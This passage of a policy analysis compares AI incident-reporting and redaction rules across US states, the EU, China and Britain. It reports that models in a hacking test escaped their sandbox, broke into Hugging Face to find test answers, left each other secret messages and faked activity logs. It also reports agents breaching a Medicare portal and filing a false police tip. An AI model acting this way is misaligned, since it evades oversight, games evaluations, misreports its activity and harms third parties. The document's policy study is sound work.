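| Illinois, from 1 January 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | The developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
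| All three states | Critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | The developer discovers the danger | An appropriate authority, such as the police |
| EU Code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | The company becomes aware of its model's involvement | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
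| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | 5 days | As above | As above |
| EU Code | Death of a person | 10 days | As above | As above |
| EU Code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days | As above | As above |
| China, critical infrastructure operators | Cybersecurity incident graded "relatively major" or worse | 1 hour | The operator discovers the incident | The sector's regulator and the police |
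| China, most other network operators | As above | 4 hours | As above | Provincial internet regulator |
| Britain | No duty specific to AI | None | None | Nobody |

SB 53 does not define when a company has "discovered" an incident. A company could spend weeks investigating strange behaviour before deciding that it was a critical safety incident, and then claim 15 more days. New York's RAISE Act makes this harder, because the 72 hours can start as soon as the company knows enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. But the Act lists two starting points joined by "or", so a slow company might argue that it can use the later one. Illinois kept only the reasonable-belief test.

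The 24-hour rule applies only to an event that already counts as a critical safety incident. The warning goes to whichever authority is appropriate for the emergency, which may not be the office that receives ordinary reports.

The states require little information. On their reporting forms, a company gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short and plain description, and whether the event involved internal use of a model. It may amend the report if it learns more later, but does not have to.

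Signatories of the EU Code must provide much more. The initial report covers the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model involved, evidence of its involvement, and what the company has done or recommends that officials do. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to require a report. After the initial report, the company must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report with a root cause analysis within 60 days of the resolution. An incident counts as resolved once the company has taken corrective measures, so the company has some control over when the final report is due.

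These deadlines apply only to companies that signed the Code. Meta, for example, did not sign it. The AI Act itself requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay" but sets no fixed number of days.

China sets the shortest deadlines, but they apply to network incidents. They cover anyone who runs a network in China or provides a service over one, including a company with a public chatbot. The incident has to harm a network, an information system or the data in it, and be fairly large, such as a leak of personal information about more than a million people. If a developer found that its model had been deceiving its testers, the rules would not apply unless the deception caused such harm. Separately, China's 2023 measures on generative AI require companies that find illegal content to stop it and report it, but set no deadline in hours.

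In Britain, a company that becomes aware of a personal data breach likely to put people at risk must tell the data protection regulator within 72 hours. The rule covers companies of every kind, including AI developers, but it would not require a developer to report losing control of an AI system if no personal data was exposed.

### What counts as an incident

California, New York and Illinois use the same definition of a critical safety incident. It covers four kinds of event:

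1. someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or takes them without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury;
2. a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
3. the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
4. a model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such deception, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

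The first three kinds of incident all require harm. For the second, the harm must come from a catastrophic risk, which has a threshold of more than 50 casualties or a billion dollars in damage. Legal researchers Arnold and Llerena point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026) that governments would hear about most events of that size anyway. Only the fourth kind can give officials a warning before anyone is hurt, and it applies only if all its conditions are met.

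Under the AI Act, a serious incident is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to even one person's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches, but the Act's list does not mention them, and the Code's glossary gives priority to the Act's definitions. A company could therefore argue that it must report a breach only if the breach also caused one of the listed harms. The AI Office would probably reject that reading, because the Code's five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches would then almost never apply.

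The imagined virology model shows how far the definitions differ.

| Imagined event | American states | EU Code |
|---|---|---|
| A thief copies the model's weights, and nobody is hurt | No report | 5 days |
| A user dies after following the model's bad medical advice | Probably no report | 10 days |
| The model hacks a shipping company and causes $200 million of damage | No report, unless it also deceived its developer in the way described above | 5 days |
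| The model falsifies its activity logs during ordinary work, which shows a materially higher catastrophic risk but causes no harm | 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York and Illinois | No incident deadline |

The stolen weights are the clearest example of a short deadline that achieves little. New York's 72-hour deadline is shorter than the EU's five days, but it wouldn't apply until somebody used the stolen model to injure a person, which might be a year later or never. The last row shows the reverse, because in Europe deception without harm is at most a near miss (a serious incident that could have happened but didn't), which may call for an updated Model Report but not an incident report.

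### OpenAI and Hugging Face, July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It had reduced the safeguards that normally make them refuse such work, and was running the models in an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. The models escaped that environment, and some of them broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

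| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI sees AI agents leaving messages for each other and reaching the internet, neither of which OpenAI allowed |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage, but the staff in charge do not grasp what the agents have been doing |
| 10–13 July | Agents obtain Hugging Face credentials and break into its systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an AI agent has attacked it, without knowing whose |
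| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its own models to the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly discloses its involvement |
| 28 July | OpenAI adds that its models had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on other services |
| 10 August | A California official tells legislators that SB 53 did not require a report |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its full technical report, and the non-profits METR and Redwood Research publish an independent one |

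OpenAI disclosed the breach publicly one day after it made the connection. If the breach had been reportable and OpenAI discovered it on 20 July, the deadline would have been 23 July under the New York and Illinois rules, 25 July under the EU Code and 4 August in California. OpenAI's blog post came before all of these deadlines, but it was not a report to a regulator. An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had also been in contact with law enforcement and other authorities, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

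The warning signs in late May make the company look slower. No one had attacked Hugging Face yet, so there was no breach to report, but some of the agents' behaviour might already have been the fourth kind of incident. If so, the 15-day deadline, counted from 26 May, would have been 10 June, a month before the attack. Different people saw the behaviour in May and ran the response in July, and SB 53 does not settle whether a company has discovered something when only one team knows about it. Under New York's test, a court could more easily find that the company had learned enough in May.

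### Did California's law apply?

The state answered at a joint hearing of two Assembly committees. The agenda in the California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) lists OpenAI and Anthropic as speaking ahead of the Office of Emergency Services. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director in the office, said the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The office later told Mission Local that SB 53 is not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

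Nobody was injured and no published estimate puts the damage near a billion dollars, so the first three kinds of incident are easy to rule out. The fourth is harder to rule out. Arnold and Llerena went through its conditions in July, before most of the facts were public.

They thought the models might have used deception against OpenAI, since the models bypassed its restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers. But the models might also have simply used every available means to solve the task, and nobody outside the company knew whether they had tried to hide what they did. The independent August report supports the deception explanation. According to Mission Local's summary, the report found that agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs.

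KQED wrote that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. That reading seems too broad. The act excludes deception only when it occurs in an evaluation designed to elicit it, and OpenAI had designed this one to measure hacking. Arnold and Llerena also thought the deception arguably fell outside the exclusion.

The remaining question is whether the incident demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk, the condition Arnold and Llerena considered most difficult. OpenAI could say that its models did little damage while pursuing a narrow aim, and that skill at hacking does not by itself make a billion-dollar loss foreseeable. The state could reply that the act lists an unsupervised cyberattack as one of the routes to catastrophe, and that these models had just carried one out against a real company. In August OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot"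 for the world.

Both positions are reasonable. But Snow gave the state's answer 16 days before the two detailed reports came out, and their evidence of deception weakens that answer. Attorney General Rob Bonta has since announced an investigation into the hack. He can bring a case under SB 53 if he thinks OpenAI should have filed a report.

One of the models was unreleased, but that did not exempt it from California's SB 53, which covers any general-purpose model above its computing threshold. The reporting form includes a question about internal use. OpenAI describes the unreleased model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model it named.

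### The same breach under the other rules

The outcome would have been the same in New York and Illinois, because they use California's definition, but the deadline would have been shorter. New York's act, however, applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, so a company might not have to report an incident with a prototype it had trained and run entirely elsewhere.

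The EU Code fits the event much better. Models took part in a cyberattack on another company, which should count as a serious cybersecurity breach, and OpenAI has signed the Code. But it is unclear whether the rules cover a model that is not on the market. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model is placed on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. According to OpenAI (2026), the unreleased model was an internal research prototype that the company never intended to release. The Act uses "real-world conditions" to refer to planned trials, though one could argue that the phrase also covers a test that spilled onto the live internet.

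There are two good arguments against this exemption. First, the Code commits companies to report serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", which under the Code includes development before release, and the Commission holds that some duties begin with a model's main training run. Second, GPT-5.6 Sol also took part in the attack and copied some of Hugging Face's private test data to a public page. If that model was on the EU market at the time, OpenAI would have had to report its involvement even if the prototype was exempt.

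The EU rules were not yet enforceable on 25 July, because the AI Office's powers began on 2 August. Benifei's complaint about the blog post suggests that OpenAI did not tell the office first, though the Commission does not appear to have said whether the company filed a formal report on the breach.

The EU's requirement to send updates would have mattered at least as much as its deadline. An initial report on 25 July could not have included the August findings, and might well have left out the warning signs in May. An update would have been due by 22 August if the incident was still unresolved, followed by a final report with the root cause. Under the American rules, OpenAI could have sent California a few sentences in July and no updates after that.

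### Late notice to the organisations affected

Hugging Face detected the attack and began to contain it before it heard from OpenAI. Other organisations have learned much later what an AI agent did to them.

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the government did not find out until September. The prime minister called the incident "completely unacceptable", although he considered its direct effects minor (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026).

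In July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The police system marked it as spam, so it probably didn't take up anyone's time. The Business Times reported that the police still called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Mission Local describes a third case, in which Reuters found in September that OpenAI agents had hijacked a German website in May.

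A shorter deadline for reports to regulators would not necessarily have helped. The incident sections of the three state laws and the EU Code do not require a developer to notify organisations harmed by its model. If the Medicare breach had been reportable in California, the report would have gone to the state government, and SB 53's clause on sharing such reports does not mention foreign governments. Other laws, such as data breach laws, may require notice to the people affected, but they usually place that duty on the organisation whose data leaked, which can't give notice until it learns of the breach.

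The Philadelphia case also falls outside the definitions. The tip injured nobody, and Haiku is Anthropic's line of small models, so version 4.5 may be below the computing threshold. California encourages developers to report incidents with models below the threshold but does not require it. Even if Anthropic had been required to report the tip within 72 hours, that period would not have started until the company noticed it. A developer with poor monitoring therefore has more time to report under all these laws than one that checks its logs every day.

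### What the public eventually learns

All three states exempt incident reports from public-records requests, so the public is supposed to learn about incidents from annual reports that combine the information from them and leave out the companies' names.

California's Office of Emergency Services must produce these reports from 1 January 2027. New York's reports begin on 1 January 2028 and may also recommend changes to the law. Illinois has until 1 January 2029 to produce its first. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls the Illinois report public, though the act only requires the agency to send it to the General Assembly and the Governor. Reports to a legislature normally become public. All three states' reports must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

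An incident that a company reports to New York in January 2027 may therefore not appear in any official document for a year, and an incident reported to Illinois that month could take two years to appear. By then, the company may have replaced the model several times.

The first California report may also contain little. It covers critical safety incidents that the office has reviewed, and the office has said that the best-known incident of 2026 did not qualify. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that no frontier company had met SB 53's thresholds for an incident report when the law passed. She added that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

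Even with the names removed, readers will probably guess the company if the report describes one incident in useful detail, because only a few companies train models this large. Other developers can't learn much from a description vague enough to prevent this.

The EU Code does not require anyone to publish incident reports, even in summary. KQED notes that there is no public disclosure requirement for AI incidents like California's for data breaches. It also notes that, as of July, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers to have disclosed a containment failure. Meta disclosed one soon afterwards. The absence of reports from other companies does not show that their models behaved better.

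Almost everything publicly known about the Hugging Face breach comes from what OpenAI and Hugging Face chose to publish or let others examine. The account is long and often unflattering to OpenAI, but the company set limits on what it covers. Mission Local reports that METR and Redwood Research agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had investigated the problem, and could study only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July. That period excludes the warning signs from late May.

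### Proposals to widen reporting

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED in July that he still considered it strong. In September he told Mission Local that SB 1047, his earlier bill, would have covered the breach. He has a good case, because SB 1047 would have given developers 72 hours to report incidents that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, and one of its examples was a model acting on its own in a way no user had requested. The state would still have had to show the increased risk, but would not have needed to prove deception.

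Arnold and Llerena object that, under the present definition, a company has to know whether its model was deceptive, and whether the risk of catastrophe has risen, before it knows whether to file a report. Often nobody can answer those questions without the investigation that a report is supposed to prompt. They propose instead that developers report events that would change what the government or the public believes about the risks. These could include unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced ability in biology or hacking, and security failures. Developers would have to report the theft of a model or a loss of control even if nobody was hurt.

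They do not want every report to be fast. For most events, including ones like the Hugging Face breach, the company could deal with the problem before reporting it, or send a simple notice at once and a full account later. The EU Code already does something close to this with its initial and final reports. Agencies would have powers to investigate and adjust the rules, and could warn other companies about a weakness that affected them. The main drawback is that a test based on what would change officials' beliefs is vaguer than a list of harms, so companies would need detailed guidance to apply it.

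Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, called on 3 August for a law requiring AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents. On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it began supporting only after Newsom signed it. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, the company wants the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor those models for serious incidents and strengthen cybersecurity throughout development.

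OpenAI's definition of a serious incident is narrow, because it requires model conduct capable of getting past a third party's security controls and compromising its confidential information. The Hugging Face breach clearly fits, and the Medicare breach probably does if the agent could reach confidential data. The false tip in Philadelphia does not, because the police invite anyone to send tips. Late May was the last good opportunity to prevent the July attack, but the behaviour OpenAI's team saw then doesn't fit the definition either, unless the agents were already able to attack someone else.

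The request drew mixed replies. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, welcomed it because the idea that a model can be dangerous before release is still new to policymakers, but he found OpenAI's claim to have supported SB 53 "a little funny". Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, wrote that companies can't complain about an irresponsible race while fighting sensible rules. Pranav Dixit of Business Insider offered a more cynical reading, that OpenAI advertises how good its unreleased models are at hacking and then takes credit for slowing them down.

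Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, objected that the cost of monitoring could protect OpenAI from smaller rivals, though he accepted that the safeguards might still be needed (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). His objection is stronger against a duty to monitor every training run, which needs staff and computing power, than against a duty to report what a company has already found, which might take a few days of work.

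On 4 September, Wiener, New York assembly member Alex Bores, and Illinois representative Daniel Didech asked the leading companies to agree on an industry-wide safety pact, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). A pact could start sooner than a new law, but companies could leave it at any time.

California's legislative session had only days left when OpenAI made its request, and The Next Web reported doubts that any change could pass in time. New York may be able to act sooner because its regulator can make rules. The regulator could ask for fuller reports or add a separate duty to report thefts and near misses, but changing the definition of a critical safety incident would probably require legislation.

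## What may be redacted, and who checks?

In California and New York, a developer decides for itself what to remove from the safety documents it publishes, and no official has a routine right to see the original. In Europe, the AI Office should receive almost everything unredacted. Most of the public evidence on whether particular redactions were justified comes from METR, a non-profit evaluator whose staff have read some of Anthropic's reports in full.

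### Trade secrets and dangerous details

A developer may want to hide information because a competitor could profit from it or because an attacker could use it. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act allow redactions for both reasons. Neither defines a trade secret, so general trade secret law presumably applies. An early version of the RAISE bill, on the New York State Senate's website, included a definition that closely follows the federal one. Under that definition, information is a trade secret if its owner makes reasonable efforts to keep it secret and it has economic value because people who could profit from it do not know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive sets similar conditions.

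A method for training a model with half the usual computing power would easily qualify as a trade secret. It would be worth a great deal to rival developers but useless to someone trying to grow a virus. Rivals might pay little for a detailed record of the laboratory steps that a model got right in a weapons-related test, but an attacker could follow them. Some information, such as a cheap technique for removing a model's safeguards, is both commercially sensitive and dangerous.

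The reason for a redaction affects who should still be able to see the original. Commercial secrecy is a poor reason to keep a training method from a regulator, because officials can't easily profit from it. The method also loses value as rivals catch up, so after a few years commercial secrecy may be a poor reason to keep it from anyone. Weapons details can stay dangerous for decades, and every extra copy could be stolen.

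Embarrassing results are harder to classify. A company might lose sales if customers learned that its model had failed a safety test, so keeping the result secret has some value. But trade-secret law mainly protects knowledge that a rival could use, and a rival could do little with this result except advertise it. A company's lawyers could argue that the result is a trade secret, but a court would probably be reluctant to agree.

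### The redaction rules

The table draws on AGORA's copy of SB 53, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* and the Future of Life Institute's copy of the EU Code.

| Document | What the developer may remove | Must it explain the cut? | Who sees the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published documents, California and New York | What it must hide to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey another law | Yes, as far as the reason for the cut allows | No official as a matter of routine |
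| Public summaries, EU Code | Sensitive commercial information, and details that would weaken safeguards or security | The Code does not require it | AI Office |
| Model Report, EU Code | Only what national security laws require | The Code does not require it | Nobody at the AI Office, for the parts removed |
| Filing, China | No published right to withhold what officials ask for | Not applicable | Internet regulator |
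| Report by a voluntary evaluator | Whatever the contract allows | Depends on the contract | The evaluator, within its agreed access |

California and New York allow a redaction only if it is "necessary" for one of the listed purposes. That standard is fairly strict, but nobody has to approve a redaction before publication. The acts also do not require the developer to weigh its own interest against the public's, so it may redact a real trade secret even if readers badly need the information.

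SB 53 requires the developer to describe the character of each redaction, justify it, and keep the redacted text for five years, but does not specify when the five years begin. If they run from publication, a developer could destroy the redacted text while people were still using the model. The New York State Senate's early version of the RAISE bill avoided this problem by requiring developers to keep an unredacted copy of their safety protocol (the bill's term for a framework) for as long as the model was deployed, plus five years.

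These rules apply only to information that the company removes from a document, not to information it never included. Because SB 53 requires only summaries, a developer can leave out a method, a score or a doubtful result without marking the gap or giving a reason. A short system card with no redactions may therefore contain less information than a long one with many. The ban on misleading statements is the main legal limit on such omissions.

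The EU's standard for public summaries is looser in one respect, because "sensitive commercial information" covers more than trade secrets. Sales forecasts, for instance, might be commercially sensitive without qualifying as trade secrets. But the AI Office holds the full Model Report and can compare it with the public version.

The exception for national security laws could matter for American companies, which may test their models on classified US information about nuclear weapons. The Code lets them leave such material out of the Model Report. The AI Office would then have to rely on a description of the result, and the law might not allow even that. Companies can also redact incident reports where other EU laws require it, for example to protect personal data.

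Under China's law on state secrets, by contrast, government bodies decide what is secret and classify it as top secret, secret or confidential. A revision that took effect in May 2024 also requires agencies to protect "work secrets", which are not state secrets but could cause harm if leaked. A regulator could plausibly apply this label to the test questions and blocked keywords in a filing, although it is not publicly known whether any has. The 2023 measures on generative AI require companies to explain their training data and algorithms to inspectors on request. The inspectors must keep any state or trade secrets they learn confidential.

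### Who can challenge a redaction

A Californian who suspects that a company has hidden too much can complain to the Attorney General, but only the Attorney General can sue. The state would have to argue that the document was so heavily redacted that it no longer complied with the act. *S. 8828* gives New York's Attorney General a similar power and expressly rules out private lawsuits. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

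It is hard to prove that a redaction was unnecessary without reading the redacted text. Neither act entitles the Attorney General, or the office that receives the company's reports, to the unredacted document on request. The Attorney General could probably subpoena it under general investigative powers, but would first need a reason to investigate. A protected employee in California could provide one by reporting that a passage marked as a trade secret contains no trade secret. An implausible justification published next to the redaction could also prompt an investigation.

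The law firm ZwillGen warned developers in *California SB 53 and Other Developing AI Legislation* (2025) not to redact so much that their disclosures lose their value. The advice is sensible, but a company that ignores it runs little risk as long as nobody compares the redacted and unredacted versions.

New York nearly adopted a stronger rule. The RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it, would have required developers to publish a redacted protocol and give the Attorney General the unredacted one on request, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. It would also have required them to keep test records detailed enough for an outsider to repeat the tests. The version that takes effect in January contains neither requirement.

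New York's new AI office could recover part of this through its rules. Under *S. 8828*, one requirement the office may consider is that companies send it their frameworks. It would have to ask for the full text, because it can already read the public version.

If it did, journalists could request the text under New York's Freedom of Information Law. The Business Council of New York State's *S.5000 (Hoylman-Sigal)/A.1410 (Rosenthal)*, a memo on a bill to change that law, explains that a company seeking the trade-secret exemption must give its reasons in writing and prove that it qualifies. At present, companies can redact passages of a framework without proving anything. The bill would also have made companies propose an expiry date for the exemption, at most three years away. SB 53 sets no expiry date for redactions, although one would suit training methods well.

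Illinois will require large developers to hire an auditor from 2028, and the auditor will be able to read unredacted versions. In the EU, the AI Office can question a redaction at any time, but the Code has no procedure for a reader to do so. The reader's best option is to request the full document from the Commission and, if it refuses, to complain to the Ombudsman or go to court.

In China, people can also ask agencies for documents and sue over a refusal. Agencies may release trade secrets if withholding them would seriously harm the public interest, but they may not release state secrets. Disputes about whether something is a state secret go to the secrecy authorities, so a court is unlikely to overturn that classification.

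### What Anthropic removed from its risk reports

Anthropic has published several reports on the risk of sabotage, which it defines as a model acting on its own in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The company gave METR both the redacted and unredacted drafts of the first report, a pilot. METR (2025) concluded that the redactions were "justified on balance".

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) gives more detail about the next report, on Claude Opus 4.6. METR judged the redactions by what kind of information Anthropic had removed, whether its stated reasons were right, whether the redactions fairly balanced the company's interests against the public's, and whether the removed text mattered to any of METR's disagreements with the report. The requirement to balance these interests makes this standard more demanding than SB 53's.

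The public version of the Opus 4.6 report had five redactions, each with a footnote. Anthropic attributed four of them to intellectual property. METR agreed about three but found the fourth passage commercially sensitive rather than intellectual property. Anthropic attributed the fifth to public safety, and METR thought "public safety and operational security" would have been more accurate. METR thought publishing any of the five passages would have harmed Anthropic somewhat without greatly improving the public's understanding of the risk, though it would still have published part of one.

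Readers of the public version therefore seem to have missed little because of the redactions. They missed more because Anthropic left some information out of the report and gave it to METR privately. METR sent Anthropic more than two dozen questions and learned from the answers that one experiment, on whether the model could secretly complete a harmful side task, had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability. That made METR slightly less worried about this ability and slightly more worried that other experiments had undetected faults. METR also learned that an automated check of the model's training tasks had failed on 4 per cent of them, though Anthropic's staff had then looked at those tasks themselves.

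Some of the answers reduced METR's concerns, so the information Anthropic kept private was not all bad news. But METR did not review whether Anthropic should have included it in the report, and SB 53's redaction clause would not have required the company to disclose the omission.

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report argued that Opus 4.6 could not automate scientific research, relying mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic employees. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the report had no marked redactions to assess, but its argument depended heavily on unpublished evidence. Anthropic had written that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR learned in correspondence that one of them had never directly answered that question. The lowest answer the survey offered was a probability below 50 per cent, so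 the other 15 might have meant anything from 1 to 49 per cent.

METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests and the model's months in public use. It judged the report's evidence inadequate to support that conclusion. It also expected Anthropic to correct the sentence about the survey. A reader without access to the correspondence could have criticised the small sample but would not have known that the sentence was wrong.

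METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), on AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, addresses the same problem with a short statement near the beginning. METR states that, except where noted, it had seen no redacted information from the four companies that was important to its conclusions. Readers have to trust METR about this, but they at least learn that the hidden material would not have changed its view.

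In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that its monitoring of AI agents did not cover all their activity and that there were simple ways to switch it off. It described the specific weaknesses only in the unredacted version, to keep them out of search engines and training data, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). This less familiar kind of redaction is meant to guard against future models as well as human attackers, since a model that had read about the weaknesses during training might use them. rud.is called the decision reasonable but a notable gap in transparency.

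Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to represent the public interest in how the company is run, could have requested an outside review of the August report. It had not done so, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a commentary that recommends requesting one next time. Fixing the monitoring would remove most of the reason for the redaction, but SB 53 does not require a company to restore a passage once the danger has passed.

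### What evaluators may publish

Anthropic allowed METR to publish these criticisms. The two had signed a nondisclosure agreement, and Anthropic checked the text on automated research before publication, mainly to remove sensitive information. It also had a general right to veto METR's entire review, but it removed nothing. METR could have told readers about any redactions and was free throughout to mention that its review was under way, so a veto would have been easy to notice.

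OpenAI had similar control over what METR could publish about its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. The company had argued in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that independent assessments help to validate safety claims and protect against blind spots. It gave METR access to the model's raw written reasoning, but METR (2026) warned at the start of its post that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post. A legal team might need to check for trade secrets, but it is harder to see why communications staff, whose job is to protect the company's reputation, should have to approve an independent finding.

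The terms had improved by 15 October, when Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements in mid-November with four embedded evaluators: METR; Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models; Transluce, a non-profit that builds tools for examining models; and Goodfire, a company that studies models' internal workings. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

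The scope of an evaluator's agreement may matter as much as the right to publish. An evaluator whose agreement covers only deception might not see a worrying biology result. "Confidential information" could also cover far more than trade secrets and dangerous details, because companies often treat everything unpublished as confidential. How freely the evaluators can publish will depend on how OpenAI applies that term to embarrassing findings.

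Anthropic compared the METR staff to resident bank examiners, who work inside large banks. The comparison is only partly right, because bank examiners are officials with legal powers and a bank cannot send them away. METR has access because Anthropic agreed to it, and the company could presumably end the arrangement or decline to renew it. But METR can publish its findings, while examiners' findings about a particular bank normally stay confidential.

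### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also learn about a company by talking to its staff, and a dispute at OpenAI shows that those conversations can be risky. On 9 October the company announced it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

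The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged staff from openly disagreeing about safety.

The public evidence does not show who is right. OpenAI has good reason to enforce rules on sensitive information, and an employee can break them out of sincere concern about safety. Outsiders would need to see the messages and policies to judge whether there was a serious breach, and whether OpenAI treats similar breaches on other subjects the same way.

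SB 53 might not have protected the researchers even if their account is entirely correct, because it does not list outside evaluators among the people employees can safely take concerns to. An employee who notices that a report to METR omits an important result would be safer telling the state than telling METR, even though METR may have a copy of the report and the state has no routine access to it.

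### One test and four readers

Suppose a large American developer that has signed the EU Code wants to know whether its new model helps beginners with dangerous biology. It recruits 400 people with no laboratory training and gives them a task that uses a harmless virus but requires the same skills as growing a dangerous one. Half use the model with its safeguards off, and the rest use only a search engine. Of the 200 people with the model, 80 succeed (40 per cent), compared with 50 of the 200 without it (25 per cent).

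The model therefore raised the success rate by 15 percentage points. The company's framework sets the threshold for serious risk at 20 points, so the company concludes that the model is below it. But a test of 400 people gives only an estimate. The standard error of the difference is √(0.40 × 0.60 / 200 + 0.25 × 0.75 / 200), or about 4.6 points, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 6 to 24 points. The true gain could be above the threshold, as a staff biologist has argued in a memo.

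The table shows what each reader would see if the company published only what SB 53 clearly requires. The embedded evaluator has access similar to an employee's.

| Part of the record | Public | California's Office of Emergency Services | EU AI Office | Embedded evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model is below the threshold | Yes | Yes, from the public report | Yes | Yes |
| Success rates of 40 and 25 per cent | No | No | Yes | Yes |
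| 200 people in each group | No | No | Yes, as part of how the company ran the test | Yes |
| Laboratory tasks | No | No | A description, with more on request | Yes |
| Conversations with the model | No | No | At least five random samples, with more on request | Yes |
| Method for switching off the safeguards | No | No | A description | Yes |
| The biologist's memo | No | No | Only if the company includes it or the office demands it | Yes, if the access covers internal discussions |

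The state office sees no more than the public does. The company's confidential summaries are about internal use, and this test concerns misuse by customers, so it may not appear in them.

Suppose the company decides to publish a fuller account and redact parts of it. It could justify removing the laboratory tasks and the conversations on grounds of public safety, and the method for switching off the safeguards because it is both dangerous and a trade secret. It would struggle to justify removing the success rates or the size of the groups, which would be of little use to an attacker or a rival. A reader needs only those three numbers to calculate the interval and see that the result is uncertain.

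If the company redacted the group sizes anyway and labelled them "confidential study design", a reader in California could complain but would have no way to check whether the label was accurate. The AI Office would notice at once, though its duty of confidentiality might stop it from telling anyone. An embedded evaluator on Anthropic's October terms could write that the gain might exceed the threshold, and the company could not veto the report. The evaluator might also be able to publish the numbers, depending on how narrow the permitted redactions were.

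## What does publication achieve, and where does it fall short?

Published test results have helped outsiders correct a misleading score, accuse a developer of breaking its own rules, and argue for new laws. But the reports rarely contain enough detail for anyone to repeat a test. Companies also often change their promises without clearly announcing it, and they may never publish a report on a model they don't release.

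The case for publication is that it lets outsiders find errors the company missed, lets critics hold a developer to its promises, lets rivals and buyers compare companies, and lets policymakers learn about dangers early enough to act.

### Finding errors

In the system card OpenAI published for its model o3 in April 2025, o3 and an older model, o1, both scored 59 per cent on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, which suggested that o3 was no better at this work. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) explain in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* why that was misleading. OpenAI had asked the models to pick a single correct answer to each question. SecureBio, which created the test, recommends asking for every correct answer, which is much harder. When SecureBio tested both models that way, o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 only 35 per cent. OpenAI's version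 had probably become too easy to show the difference between them.

SecureBio published the recommendation after the card came out, so OpenAI could not have followed it. But the card did state the format of the questions, so readers could see why the two sets of scores differed. The card alone would not have been enough for the correction, which also depended on SecureBio having the questions and access to both models.

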